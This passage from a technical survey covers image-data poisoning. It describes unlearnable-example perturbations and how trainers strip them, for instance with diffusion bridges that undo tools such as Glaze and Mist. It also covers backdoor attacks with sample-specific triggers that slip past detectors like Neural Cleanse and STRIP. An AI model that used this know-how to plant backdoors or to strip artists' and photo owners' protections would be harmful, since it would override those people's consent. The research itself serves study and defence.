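| Error-minimising | No | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | No | 7.96 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive | No | 13.77 | 13.03 |

With all four class-wise perturbations, the network's accuracy comes within about three points of its accuracy on clean images after the same projection. The projection lowers accuracy on clean images by about four points. It removes as many dimensions as there are classes, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say could be a problem for small images. They also found that training the linear model for longer often made the results worse, possibly because of overfitting.

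The projection fails against targeted error-maximising noise, even though a linear model can fit that noise perfectly when the noise is separated from the images. In step 1, the linear model has to detect the noise within the images, which is harder.

These results support Yu and colleagues' preference for varied perturbations but make their reason for it less important. Although leaks are a danger to a class-wise perturbation, the trainer can remove the perturbation even without a leak. However, the tests use small pictures with the pattern always in the same place. If a trainer scraped photographs of many sizes and cropped them differently, a pattern added before the cropping would be harder to estimate, though it would probably also be a weaker shortcut.

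### Perturbations that differ but share a pattern

The projection also removes most of the effect of Yu and colleagues' own synthetic perturbations, which differ from image to image. Each of these comes from a random point near its class's corner of a cube. Ignoring the final rescaling, it is

$$\delta_i=B(c+z_i)$$

where c is the class's corner, zᵢ is the variation for image i, and B stands for enlarging the coordinates into blocks of pixels. The variations average out over the class, which leaves B(c).

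Suppose one pair leaks, and the trainer subtracts its perturbation δ₁ from every other image in the class. The corner cancels, leaving B(zᵢ − z₁) in image i. All the images share the term −z₁, so a common pattern remains, but it is weaker than before if the variation is small compared with the corner. With k leaked pairs, the trainer can subtract the average perturbation, and the shared remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Leaks therefore endanger the whole class here too, although the trainer needs more pairs. Yu and colleagues' synthetic method follows their advice only in that no two perturbations are identical.

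Per-sample error-minimising noise is an intermediate case. Accuracy recovers to 65.17%, which suggests that much of the noise repeats across the class in a form that the linear model can learn. With autoregressive noise, the rule that generates the noise repeats, but the noise itself averages out to almost nothing, and the projection does not help against it.

The usual division into class-wise and per-sample methods hides these differences. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to stop models from learning or retaining data, classifies both the synthetic and the autoregressive perturbations as class-wise, presumably because each class has its own corner or rule. How much a class's perturbations have in common is a better guide to the risk than whether any two are identical.

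### Why poisoners still reuse perturbations

Huang and colleagues warned in 2021 that class-wise noise "may get more easily exposed", but they also considered it more practical. Once the pattern for a class exists, an owner can add it to a new photograph without further computation. Class-wise noise also worked better against networks that differed from the ResNet-18 surrogate. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11, an older design, reached 29.00% accuracy with per-sample noise and 16.93% with class-wise noise.

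A shared perturbation can also serve as a key. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention a scheme that locks a dataset with a class-wise perturbation, which only someone who knows the exact perturbation is supposed to be able to remove. The owner can then give authorised users access without sending them a second copy of the data. However, a single leaked pair of a clean example and its perturbed version reveals the perturbation for that whole class.

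The most extreme form of reuse changes a single pixel. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) chooses one position and one colour for each class and sets that pixel to that colour in every image of the class. The search covers all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours, such as pure red or white, which makes 8,192 combinations. The chosen combination is the one that differs most, and most consistently, from what the class's images normally have at that position. The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no surrogate model. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 15.56% accuracy on clean images.

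Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned the pixel or the image itself by moving the perturbations onto other training images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for a network trained on error-minimising noise. The pixel behaves much like a backdoor trigger, as one would expect of a pattern that repeats exactly.

They then varied the training. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and RandAugment applies random distortions and colour changes. Adversarial training alters each image within the 8/255 bound to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered images. The figures are ResNet-18's percentage accuracies on clean test images.

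| Training | Error-minimising noise | One pixel | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.58 | 15.56 | 16.67 |
| Cutout | 25.83 | 61.68 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 51.66 | 71.18 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 36.26 | 79.70 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial training | 83.02 | 11.08 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.06 | 44.86 | 46.23 |

Adversarial training defeats the error-minimising noise but not the pixel, because the pixel isn't held to the 8/255 bound and can change by far more than adversarial training allows for. Cutout and RandAugment work better against the pixel than the noise, because they often hide or alter a single pixel but leave much of a pattern that covers the whole image. Altering three pixels makes the method more robust, and Cutout then raises accuracy only to 25.42%, but the change is easier to see.

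None of this helps if the trainer looks for the pixel directly. A leaked pair shows its position and colour. The trainer can't recover the original value by subtraction, because each picture originally had a different colour there, but can estimate it from the neighbouring pixels. The trainer can also find the pixel without a leak, because every image in the class has exactly the same colour in that place.

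Another method, CUDA, reuses a filter. Zhang and colleagues classify it as class-wise and describe its shortcut as the blur from a convolution. If k is a class's filter and x′ = k ∗ x is the filtered image, the difference between x′ and x depends on the picture, so the trainer can't subtract one dog's difference from another dog. But the trainer can use a leaked pair of x and x′ to solve for k. A three-by-three filter, for example, has nine unknown entries, and one CIFAR-10 image gives about a thousand equations per colour channel. The trainer could then partly reverse the blur on the whole class.

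Many newer methods still reuse a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues classify seven of the eight methods that build shortcuts without gradients as class-wise, including ones for speech, text and three-dimensional scans. They also classify Li and colleagues' 2026 method for pretrained networks as class-wise.

### Contributors have to agree on the classes

A class-wise perturbation works only if the people who use it agree on the classes and on which pattern goes with each one. If one tool assigns a pattern to dogs and another assigns the same pattern to cats, the pattern predicts neither label. Even if everyone agrees, the perturbation may fail because the trainer chooses the labels. A photograph that its owner protected as "dog" might go into a dataset labeled by breed, or one where the label is "animal".

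*Unlearnable Clusters* shows that the second problem is serious for existing methods. It tests them on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. It computes the perturbations using labels predicted by an ImageNet network, then trains the final model on the true breed labels. A ResNet-18 reached 62.31% accuracy when trained on clean data and between 50.86% and 54.70% when trained on data perturbed by five earlier methods, so the perturbations did little damage.

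The method proposed in *Unlearnable Clusters* doesn't use labels. A pretrained network f turns every photograph into a list of features, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the photographs into ten groups with similar features. All the photographs in group Cᵢ then receive the same perturbation δᵢ, which a small generator network produces by solving

$$\min_{\delta_i}\sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f(x+\delta_i),\,\mu_{i+1}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\tfrac{16}{255}$$

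Here μᵢ₊₁ is the centre of the next group and d measures distance, so the perturbation pushes every photograph's features towards the wrong group. The bound on the perturbation's size is twice the usual one. On the breeds dataset, accuracy fell to 12.21%, or to 4.69% when CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, supplied the features. Accuracy stayed close to random guessing when the trainer merged the breeds into 5 to 35 classes. The CLIP version was weaker on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, where accuracy was 39.78%.

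The paper also reports tests on two commercial training services whose methods were hidden. On a dataset of car models, the strongest version lowered accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu PaddlePaddle.

Contributors no longer have to agree on labels, but they are more exposed to each other's leaks than before. With ten groups, the whole platform relies on ten perturbations, and one leaked pair from each group reveals them all. The trainer wouldn't need to know which photograph belongs to which group, since it could try all ten. The defences that the paper tests, such as smoothing the images or mixing them together, don't involve this. Smoothing worked best, but it raised accuracy only from 12.21% to 24.26%.

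A trainer who knew the patterns might not even need to clean the training data, since they could presumably add the right pattern to each new photograph and use the model as it is. The model trained on the protected breeds was more than 60% accurate on test images that also carried the perturbations, about as good as a normally trained model on clean images. It had learned to tell the breeds apart only when the perturbation was present.

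Each contributor could also have their own pattern and reuse it only on their own photographs. A leak would then put all of that person's photographs at risk but no one else's. People often have old unprotected copies of pictures that they later protect, so this risk remains. In face recognition, a pattern for each person is the same as a class-wise perturbation, because each person is a class. With objects such as dogs, the network would see each contributor's pattern on fewer images, so each should be a weaker shortcut than a pattern shared by the whole class.

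### Backdoor attackers who don't coordinate

Backdoor attackers can also contribute to a shared dataset, where a lack of coordination weakens them. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) gave each attacker a different random pattern as a trigger. The trainer supplied 40% of the CIFAR-10 data, and the attackers split the other 60% equally, each poisoning a fifth of their images.

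| Number of attackers | Average attack success rate | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 45.4% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 22.3% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 74.5% |

Part of the decline must come from dilution, because each attacker has fewer images when there are more attackers. But with ten attackers, each still poisons 1.2% of the data, and Turner and colleagues needed only 0.15% for a simple patch. The one-step calculation doesn't predict such a large drop either, since random patterns barely overlap. Datta and colleagues attribute the drop to the attackers changing which features the network associates with the target class.

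More aggressive poisoning helped an attacker only when the others didn't do the same. In a test with five attackers, one doubled the setting that controls both the share of images poisoned and the size of the trigger. That attacker's success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, while no other attacker's exceeded 9.2%. When all five raised the setting to 0.9, no attacker's success rate exceeded 8.3%.

Two of the paper's tables give different success rates for what appears to be the same experiment, in which four attackers all target the "bird" class. One gives 12% to 14%, and the other gives 45% to 53%. Both ranges are well below what each trigger achieved on its own, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

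Datta and colleagues didn't test attackers who cooperate, but they acknowledge that two attackers who agreed on a trigger and a target would defeat one of their defences. In this defence, the trainer builds a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data, and uses it whenever that contributor submits an image. This kept the attackers' average success rate between 2.1% and 7.4% on CIFAR-10. If two attackers shared a trigger, the model that leaves out one attacker's images would still learn the trigger from the other's.

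Crowdsourcing gives backdoor attackers a reason to share a trigger, since each of them may control too few images to implant a backdoor alone. But if a clean image and its poisoned copy leaked from any of them, the pair would reveal the trigger, and the trainer could search the whole dataset for it.

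## Can a trainer remove perturbations that all differ?

If every image has its own perturbation, subtracting the one from a leaked pair cleans only that image. But few people write their own protection software. They use a tool that runs the same procedure on every picture. Write P for that procedure, so that the owner of a photograph x uploads x′ = P(x). The perturbation on image i is then

$$\delta_i=P(x_i)-x_i$$

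The perturbations δᵢ differ from image to image, but P stays the same. A trainer who can run P on other images can collect before-and-after pairs and use them to train a network to reverse its effect.

### Learning to reverse the tool

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *BridgePure*. Their trainer has a large collection of protected images and none of the originals. It also has a few other, unprotected images of the same kind, such as photographs from before the owner started using the tool, or ones that other guests took at a party. The trainer runs these through the tool and keeps both versions, without needing to know how the tool works. Such tools are easy to access. For example, Glaze, which artists use to protect their paintings from image generators, runs on the user's computer and doesn't check who owns a painting.

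The network that reverses P is a diffusion bridge model. An ordinary diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A diffusion bridge starts from a particular picture instead. For each pair, it uses a noisy path from the original x to the protected version x′. A standard path of this kind is

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x+s\,x'+c\sqrt{s(1-s)}\;z$$

where s runs from 0 to 1, z is random noise and c sets its strength. The noise vanishes at both ends. If a red value is 120 in the original and 126 in the protected version, it is 123 plus some noise at the halfway point.

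During training, the network receives points on these paths, along with the protected image, and learns which direction leads back to the original. The trainer then gives it a protected image that was not in its training data, and the network moves the image back towards s = 0 in 40 steps. The protected image remains an input throughout, which helps preserve fine detail. Training took about 22.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the same network can clean any number of similar images.

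Wang and colleagues split each of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training sets into 40,000 images to protect and 10,000 from which to draw pairs. They cleaned the 40,000 images and trained a ResNet-18 on them. When trained on unprotected images, the network reached 94.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.27% on CIFAR-100. The table shows its accuracy when trained on protected images, before cleaning and after cleaning with 500 or 4,000 pairs.

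| Perturbation | CIFAR-10: before | 500 pairs | 4,000 pairs | CIFAR-100: before | 500 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 13.52 | 93.86 | 93.56 | 2.02 | 67.49 | 72.44 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.10 | 93.76 | 93.81 | 36.10 | 73.69 | 73.97 |
| Error-minimising | 23.79 | 93.64 | 93.87 | 6.73 | 73.17 | 73.52 |
| GUE, from a generator trained against a classifier | 12.76 | 93.70 | 93.84 | 19.50 | 72.69 | 73.92 |
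| Synthetic | 13.85 | 93.76 | 93.93 | 2.56 | 73.33 | 74.56 |
| NTGA | 12.87 | 94.07 | 93.93 | 1.51 | 69.11 | 74.23 |
| One altered pixel | 13.67 | 93.31 | 93.50 | 12.18 | 74.18 | 74.18 |
| Robust error-minimising | 20.96 | 84.34 | 93.50 | 7.07 | 66.53 | 72.95 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 9.51 | 86.81 | 92.91 | 3.59 | 62.75 | 70.96 |

On CIFAR-10, cleaning with 500 pairs brings accuracy to within a percentage point of unprotected accuracy for seven of the nine methods. The clean images in the pairs don't explain this recovery, because when the trainer added 500 clean images to the protected set without cleaning it, accuracy averaged 49.3% across the nine methods, compared with 91.9% after cleaning.

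The autoregressive result is the most informative because orthogonal projection did nothing against autoregressive noise. Nobody could predict the noise from the original picture, but the network only has to recognise it in the protected picture, where it always follows the same rules.

Perturbations that vary take more pairs to remove. With one pattern per class on CIFAR-10, a trainer can remove the patterns by subtraction, using about ten pairs. The bridge needed about 100 pairs to reach 93% against the synthetic perturbations, and thousands against targeted error-maximising noise. But pairs are very easy to make when anyone can run the tool.

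The method also worked on photographs of 100 people's faces protected with error-minimising noise. Using 500 pairs raised accuracy from 1.72% to 87.80%, compared with 87.84% without protection. These figures are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best. A real trainer would need some clean test images to choose a setting.

### Glaze, Mist and Nightshade

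Artists use similar tools against image generators. Someone can train a public generator further on a few of an artist's paintings and then use it to make new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze makes a version of the painting in a different, public style. According to Zhang and colleagues, it then perturbs the original painting until a network's features for it resemble those of the restyled version. Mist also changes how the generator represents the painting. Nightshade is more aggressive and is designed to corrupt what a generator produces for particular prompts.

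Wang and colleagues tested Glaze and Mist, but not Nightshade, on 20 paintings by one artist, with his permission. They made 1,000 training pairs from random crops of only five or ten of his other paintings. A generator trained on the Glaze-protected paintings produced pictures full of irregular patterns, and one trained on the Mist-protected ones produced regular blocks. Once the protected paintings were cleaned, both kinds of marks disappeared from the generated pictures.

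The evidence is sample images from one artist, with no scores or ratings by other people. It shows that the marks went away, but is weaker evidence about how closely the generator copied his style.

For paintings, the trainer may not need the artist's own work. A bridge trained on protected Monets also cleaned this artist's paintings. A bridge trained on pairs from Mist removed Glaze's perturbations, and one trained on pairs from Glaze removed most of Mist's.

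### Limits and countermeasures

The attack on classifiers depends more on having pairs from the same dataset and protection method. When Wang and colleagues used pairs from CIFAR-100 to clean CIFAR-10, accuracy reached 93.43% for the altered pixel and 90.26% for the synthetic perturbations, but only 32.16% for autoregressive noise. When they used pairs from CIFAR-10 to clean CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 60% for all nine protection methods. Pairs from a different protection method also helped much less.

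The main tests also gave the trainer an advantage. The researchers computed error-minimising noise for the protected images and the pairs together, which they acknowledge leaks slightly more information than their threat model allows. This noise comes from a joint optimisation over a whole dataset, so separate runs on different images may amount to different procedures. The researchers repeated the test with three methods that they fixed before making any pairs, and 4,000 pairs still restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to at least 93%. But this test used the class-wise form of error-minimising noise, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for the per-sample form.

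They suggest three countermeasures:

- Tools could use secret settings or random seeds, so that outsiders can't reproduce the procedure.
- Providers could offer protection only as an online service, because they can't control who uses a program on someone else's computer.
- The service could verify identity and ownership, keep a register of artists' styles, and let each user protect only work in their own registered style.

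The experiments give some support for keeping settings secret, since pairs from the wrong procedure were much less useful. However, giving each owner a different procedure would probably weaken the shortcut. When the researchers applied one of five methods at random to each CIFAR-10 image, accuracy was 61.60% before any cleaning, and cleaning with 500 pairs raised it to 93.14%. The result with Monet suggests that a register of styles would have a different weakness, since a trainer could register as an artist, protect its own paintings and use those pairs against everyone else.

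### Removal without any pairs

A trainer who can't get pairs has several older options. One is adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst small change η to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+\eta),\,y_i\big)$$

If the owner's perturbation δ is also within the bound ε, then η = −δ is one of the changes the trainer must allow for, and it turns x′ back into x. Therefore

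$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+\eta),\,y_i\big)$$

If the loss on the right-hand side is low, the model's loss on the original data must also be low, even though the trainer never sees that data. This holds whether or not the perturbations differ.

A trainer can also clean the images before training. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, which are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, and keeps broad shapes. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, especially at lower quality settings. D-VAE, a method from 2024, separates the perturbation from the image using a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. It needs no clean data.

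Cai and colleagues compared these options in 2026, along with FUSE, their own protection method. The figures are ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The JPEG tests also include a low-pass filter.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Low-pass filter | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 | Adversarial training | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 90.41 | 86.09 | 82.24 | 84.99 | 93.29 |
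| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 23.56 | 69.07 | 81.93 | 84.80 | 91.42 |
| Synthetic | 13.54 | 54.16 | 76.57 | 82.03 | 84.59 | 91.20 |
| Autoregressive | 11.75 | – | – | – | 83.17 | 91.77 |
| One altered pixel | 15.56 | – | – | – | 11.08 | 88.95 |
| FUSE | 9.41 | 10.13 | 25.41 | 54.56 | 10.80 | 12.23 |

Heavy compression and adversarial training defeat most of the older perturbation methods, but they lower accuracy by about ten points even on clean data. D-VAE lowers it much less on CIFAR-10. It does worse on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues found that it restored accuracy to 54–63%, compared with 71–75% for the bridge with 4,000 pairs. Some of the figures for the older methods probably come from earlier papers.

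Data augmentation helps less. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised the accuracy of a model trained on images with error-minimising noise only to 32.83%. But some protection weakens without special effort by the trainer. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary augmentation to train a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes with class-wise error-minimising noise. It reached 47.26% accuracy, compared with 63.42% when trained on clean images.

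FUSE is designed to survive filtering. It uses a generator network to compute a perturbation for each image. At every training step, Cai and colleagues remove a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image and adjust the generator so that a surrogate model can still predict the label from what is left. Other loss terms reward perturbations that spread their energy across the spectrum, and keep the coarse and fine parts consistent with each other. The random removal matters most, since accuracy after low-pass filtering rises from 10.13% to 57.35% without it.

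The FUSE result for adversarial training is surprising because its perturbations stay within 8/255. If the trainer used the same bound, the inequality above means the network can't have reached a low adversarial loss on the protected images while failing on the originals. Either the network failed to fit the protected images, or the trainer's search missed the worst changes. A more thorough search might fix the second problem, so this figure needs an independent check. FUSE also hasn't been tested against a bridge trained on its own pairs.

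### Starting from a pretrained network

A trainer can also weaken the shortcut by starting with a pretrained network, as Li and colleagues found with error-minimising noise. Another method, designed to work across different kinds of training, failed almost completely. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 82.72% on CIFAR-10 with this method's perturbations, compared with 84.10% on clean images. The protection gradually returned as Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones. Pretraining probably weakens the shortcut because the network can already link a picture's content to its label, so the perturbation is no longer much easier to learn than the content.

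Their own method, BAIT, trains perturbations to override the content. It alternates between two steps. The first updates a pretrained surrogate on images with their own class's perturbation and their correct labels. The second puts the perturbation of another class j on an image of class i and adjusts it to lower

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{i}+\delta^{j}),\,y^{j}\big),\qquad j\neq i$$

The "parrot" perturbation must make the surrogate classify a photograph of a dog as "parrot". The method first uses wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one, then random classes, and finally the least similar classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

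BAIT also withstands moderate compression. Accuracy was 27.48% at JPEG quality 20, though it rose to 68.08% at quality 10. But Li and colleagues made BAIT resist pretraining by using class-wise perturbations, the kind of repetition that Yu and colleagues warned against.

FUSE had little effect on a large pretrained network. Cai and colleagues retrained only the last part of a CLIP image network on protected CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy fell from 90.52% to 86.24%. That was still the largest drop among the six methods they tested.

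### The trainer moves last

Since an owner can't change a picture after uploading it, the trainer can wait for better removal methods. Let M(t) be the set of removal methods available at time t, including the option of doing nothing. The best accuracy the trainer can get from protected data D′ is

$$A(t)=\max_{R\in M(t)}\ \mathrm{accuracy}\big(R(D')\big)$$

M(t) gains new methods and the old ones remain available, so A(t) can't fall. A better protection tool helps only with pictures the owner hasn't uploaded yet.

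Per-sample error-minimising noise, for example, has become less effective as countermeasures have improved. When Huang and colleagues published it in 2021, adversarial training could already restore accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 85%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, D-VAE, from 2024, reached 88.75%, and their own bridge, from a year later, reached 93.64%. Someone who protected a photograph with this noise in 2021 could not rely on it staying protected.

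*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2022) criticised this one-time protection. As Wang and colleagues summarise the argument, the protection can't cover pictures that people posted earlier, and it doesn't carry over reliably to other models. They think later methods have partly solved the second problem. The old, unprotected pictures have become more dangerous, because a trainer can now also use them to make pairs.

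A company that needs a model this year can't wait until 2030 for a removal method, and old photographs may be less useful by then. Delaying training may be enough for some photo owners, but it doesn't help someone who never wants a model to recognise their face.

The trainer can also try to repair a damaged model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks trained with six kinds of protected data. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent, within a fixed distance of their trained values, and measured accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially as they allowed larger changes, especially after training on error-maximising noise. That fits Fowl and colleagues' finding that this noise consists of real features under the wrong labels. Some methods seemed to resist repair better on ImageNet, but the networks trained on data protected by those methods had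 been fairly accurate before repair.

### What a certificate covers

One response to this problem is to prove a limit on what a model can learn. Provably unlearnable examples, or PUE, are perturbed data designed to lower such a limit, called certified learnability. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of guarantee in their own work. Let θ̂ be the weights of a particular model, and let A be accuracy on clean data. Add random normal noise κ with standard deviation σ to every weight, many times, and record the accuracy each time. For any shift v of the weights with length at most η,

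$$\Pr\big[A(\hat\theta+v+\kappa)\le t\big]\ge q\quad\text{if}\quad \Pr\big[A(\hat\theta+\kappa)\le t\big]\ge\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose q is 0.9 and η equals σ. The right-hand side is then about 0.989. If at least 98.9% of the noisy copies score 20% or less, then a noisy copy centred anywhere within distance η of θ̂ has at least a 90% chance of scoring 20% or less.

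The guarantee therefore covers random models in a region around certain weights. The trainer can leave that region by choosing another architecture, starting from a pretrained network or cleaning the files first. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody knows how to make training end inside the region without controlling the process. They add that a trainer may achieve accuracy far above the certified limit.

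Cai and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 images perturbed with PUE reached only 2.62% accuracy. Applying a low-pass filter to the images raised this to 56.23%, compared with 63.20% for clean images with the same filter. Results for vision transformers conflict. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report about 75% accuracy with PUE for a small transformer trained with augmentation, close to the 77.57% for clean data, while Cai and colleagues report 19.43% for theirs. PUE also gives every image in a class the same perturbation, and its certificate does not protect against a trainer who obtains a leaked clean image and its perturbed version, subtracts one from the other, and removes the difference from the rest of the class.

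## Can a backdoor work without a repeated pattern?

A trainer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and has no original photographs to compare the images with. Several defences therefore search for something that the triggered images have in common. Attackers responded by computing a different trigger for each image, much as data owners compute per-sample availability perturbations.

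### Defences that rely on a common trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, needs only the finished model and some clean images. For every class k, it searches for the smallest patch that turns any image into that class. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,k\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

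The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The search has to change much of each picture to make a clean model label every photograph "dog". If the model has a sticker backdoor for "parrot", a few yellow pixels are enough to produce that label. Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sizes across classes and reports a backdoor if one mask is much smaller than the rest. The method assumes that one m and one p work on every image x in the sum.

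STRIP checks images as they reach the model. It overlays the suspicious image with several clean ones, runs the model on each blend, averages the predicted probabilities and computes their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log \bar p_k$$

If the model classifies blends of a clean dog photograph with a car, a frog and other pictures evenly into five classes, the entropy H is log 5, or about 1.6. If the photograph carries the sticker, the model classifies every blend as "parrot" and H is close to zero. This test works only if the trigger still functions when other pictures are blended with it.

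SentiNet uses heat maps that mark which parts of an image most influenced the prediction, and looks for a region that recurs across images. It assumes the trigger is both compact and repeated. Another defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. It works best when the trigger is simple enough for the network to encode in a few dedicated neurons.

### One string, many perturbations

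Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* that these defences succeed mainly because attackers reuse one trigger. Their attack instead hides a short text string in each picture.

The attacker trains two networks together on clean images. An encoder E takes a photograph x and a string s and returns a picture that looks like x. A decoder tries to read the string back out of that picture. The training penalises visible changes and misread strings. The attacker then runs the encoder on some training images, always with the same string, and changes their labels to the target class. The perturbation on image x is

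$$\delta(x)=E(x,s)-x$$

An encoder generates the perturbation from both the image and a fixed string, so the perturbation differs from image to image. A network trained on the perturbed images learns to associate the string with the target label. To attack the trained network, the attacker runs a new image through the encoder with the same string.

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two different images receive the same trigger. If G(x) is the poisoned version of x and T(G(x)) is the trigger it contains, the definition is

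$$T(G(x_i))\neq T(G(x_j))\quad\text{whenever}\quad x_i\neq x_j$$

They tested the attack on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images each, and on 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. They poisoned 10% of the training images and trained a ResNet-18. The blended trigger in this comparison is a small white square at 10% strength. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | ImageNet: clean test accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | Faces: clean test accuracy | Faces: attack success |
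|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.1 |
| Stamped patch | 85.9 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 85.1 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Hidden string | 85.5 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 100 |

The hidden string worked about as well as the stamped patch, and it still succeeded more than 95% of the time when the attacker poisoned only 2% of the images.

It also did better against all six defences that Li and colleagues tried. When Fine-Pruning removed 20% of the neurons in one layer, the blended patch's success rate fell below 10%, while the hidden string's success rate stayed above 95%. Neural Cleanse recovered something like the white square from the models with fixed triggers, but only a meaningless pattern from the others. STRIP measured higher entropy for the hidden string than for the fixed triggers, and SentiNet's heat maps didn't mark the perturbations. A defence that looks for outliers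 among the network's features gave high outlier scores to clean images instead of poisoned ones. The sixth defence, which checks whether one class reacts unusually strongly to an adversarial perturbation, didn't single out the target class.

### How different are the triggers?

A fixed sticker plus one faint random pixel would meet the definition of "sample-specific", so a more useful test is whether the trigger computed for one image also works on another. When Li and colleagues tested this, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces, perhaps because, as they suggest, faces resemble each other. The face triggers therefore work almost like one repeated pattern, even though their pixels differ.

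This also means that someone who obtained a leaked face and its poisoned version could subtract one from the other and use the difference as a trigger on other faces. The experiment doesn't show whether subtracting that difference from the other poisoned faces would clean them.

The attacker uses the same encoder and string for every image because the backdoor must also work on new photographs. An encoder trained on faces produced a 99.4% success rate on ImageNet, and the backdoor also responded to nearly every image of random noise in which the encoder had hidden the string. A trainer with the matching decoder could presumably read the same string from most of the poisoned images. A trainer with access to the encoder could make pairs of images before and after encoding, as with a public protection tool.

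WaNet, another well-known attack, bends every picture slightly using the same smooth warp, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the picture. For example, shifting the row 100, 100, 160 one place to the right, and repeating the first value, gives 100, 100, 100, so the last value falls by 60. The same shift turns 50, 90, 90 into 50, 50, 90, so the middle value falls by 40. Researchers disagree about how to classify WaNet's trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes it as image-specific, which fits the pixel changes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, list it as invisible but not sample-specific, which fits the shared warp.

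A backdoor can work without any pattern in the input. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the backdoor activates when the network happens to switch off certain neurons. The attacker needs control over how the model is trained and run, which a data poisoner doesn't have.

### How the defences have done since

Later tests gave more mixed results than the original ones. Liu and colleagues scored STRIP by the probability that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.790 against a stamped patch but 0.364 against the hidden string, so it usually rated images with the hidden string as less suspicious than clean ones. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, with a larger network, it scored 0.765 against the hidden string.

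Their own method, TeCo, applies 15 kinds of damage to an image, such as noise and blur, at increasing strength. It records when the prediction changes rather than looking for a common pattern. The prediction for a clean image tends to change at similar strengths for most kinds of damage. A triggered image is less consistent, because some kinds destroy the trigger at low strength and others barely affect it. Against the hidden string, TeCo scored 0.868 on CIFAR-10 and 0.922 on the ImageNet subset. An attacker who also controlled the training loss lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded about 92% of the time, but someone who can only alter data can't do this.

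In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) compared four methods of detecting poisoned models. ABS stimulates individual neurons and monitors the output, while FeatuRE reconstructs triggers in the network's features instead of in pixels. MIST is their own method. For each attack, they trained ten poisoned models on each of four datasets. The table adds up their results to show how many of the 40 models each method detected. Where their results cover only 39 models, the table gives that total.

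| Attack | Same pattern in every image? | Neural Cleanse | ABS | FeatuRE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch | Yes | 34 | 22 | 34 | 37 |
| Blended | Yes | 23 | 25 | 14 | 37 |
| Hidden string | No | 27 | 23 | 17 of 39 | 35 |
| Input-Aware, from a generator network | No | 31 | 24 | 40 | 37 |
| WaNet | No | 18 | 18 | 39 of 39 | 35 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged, of 40 | – | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

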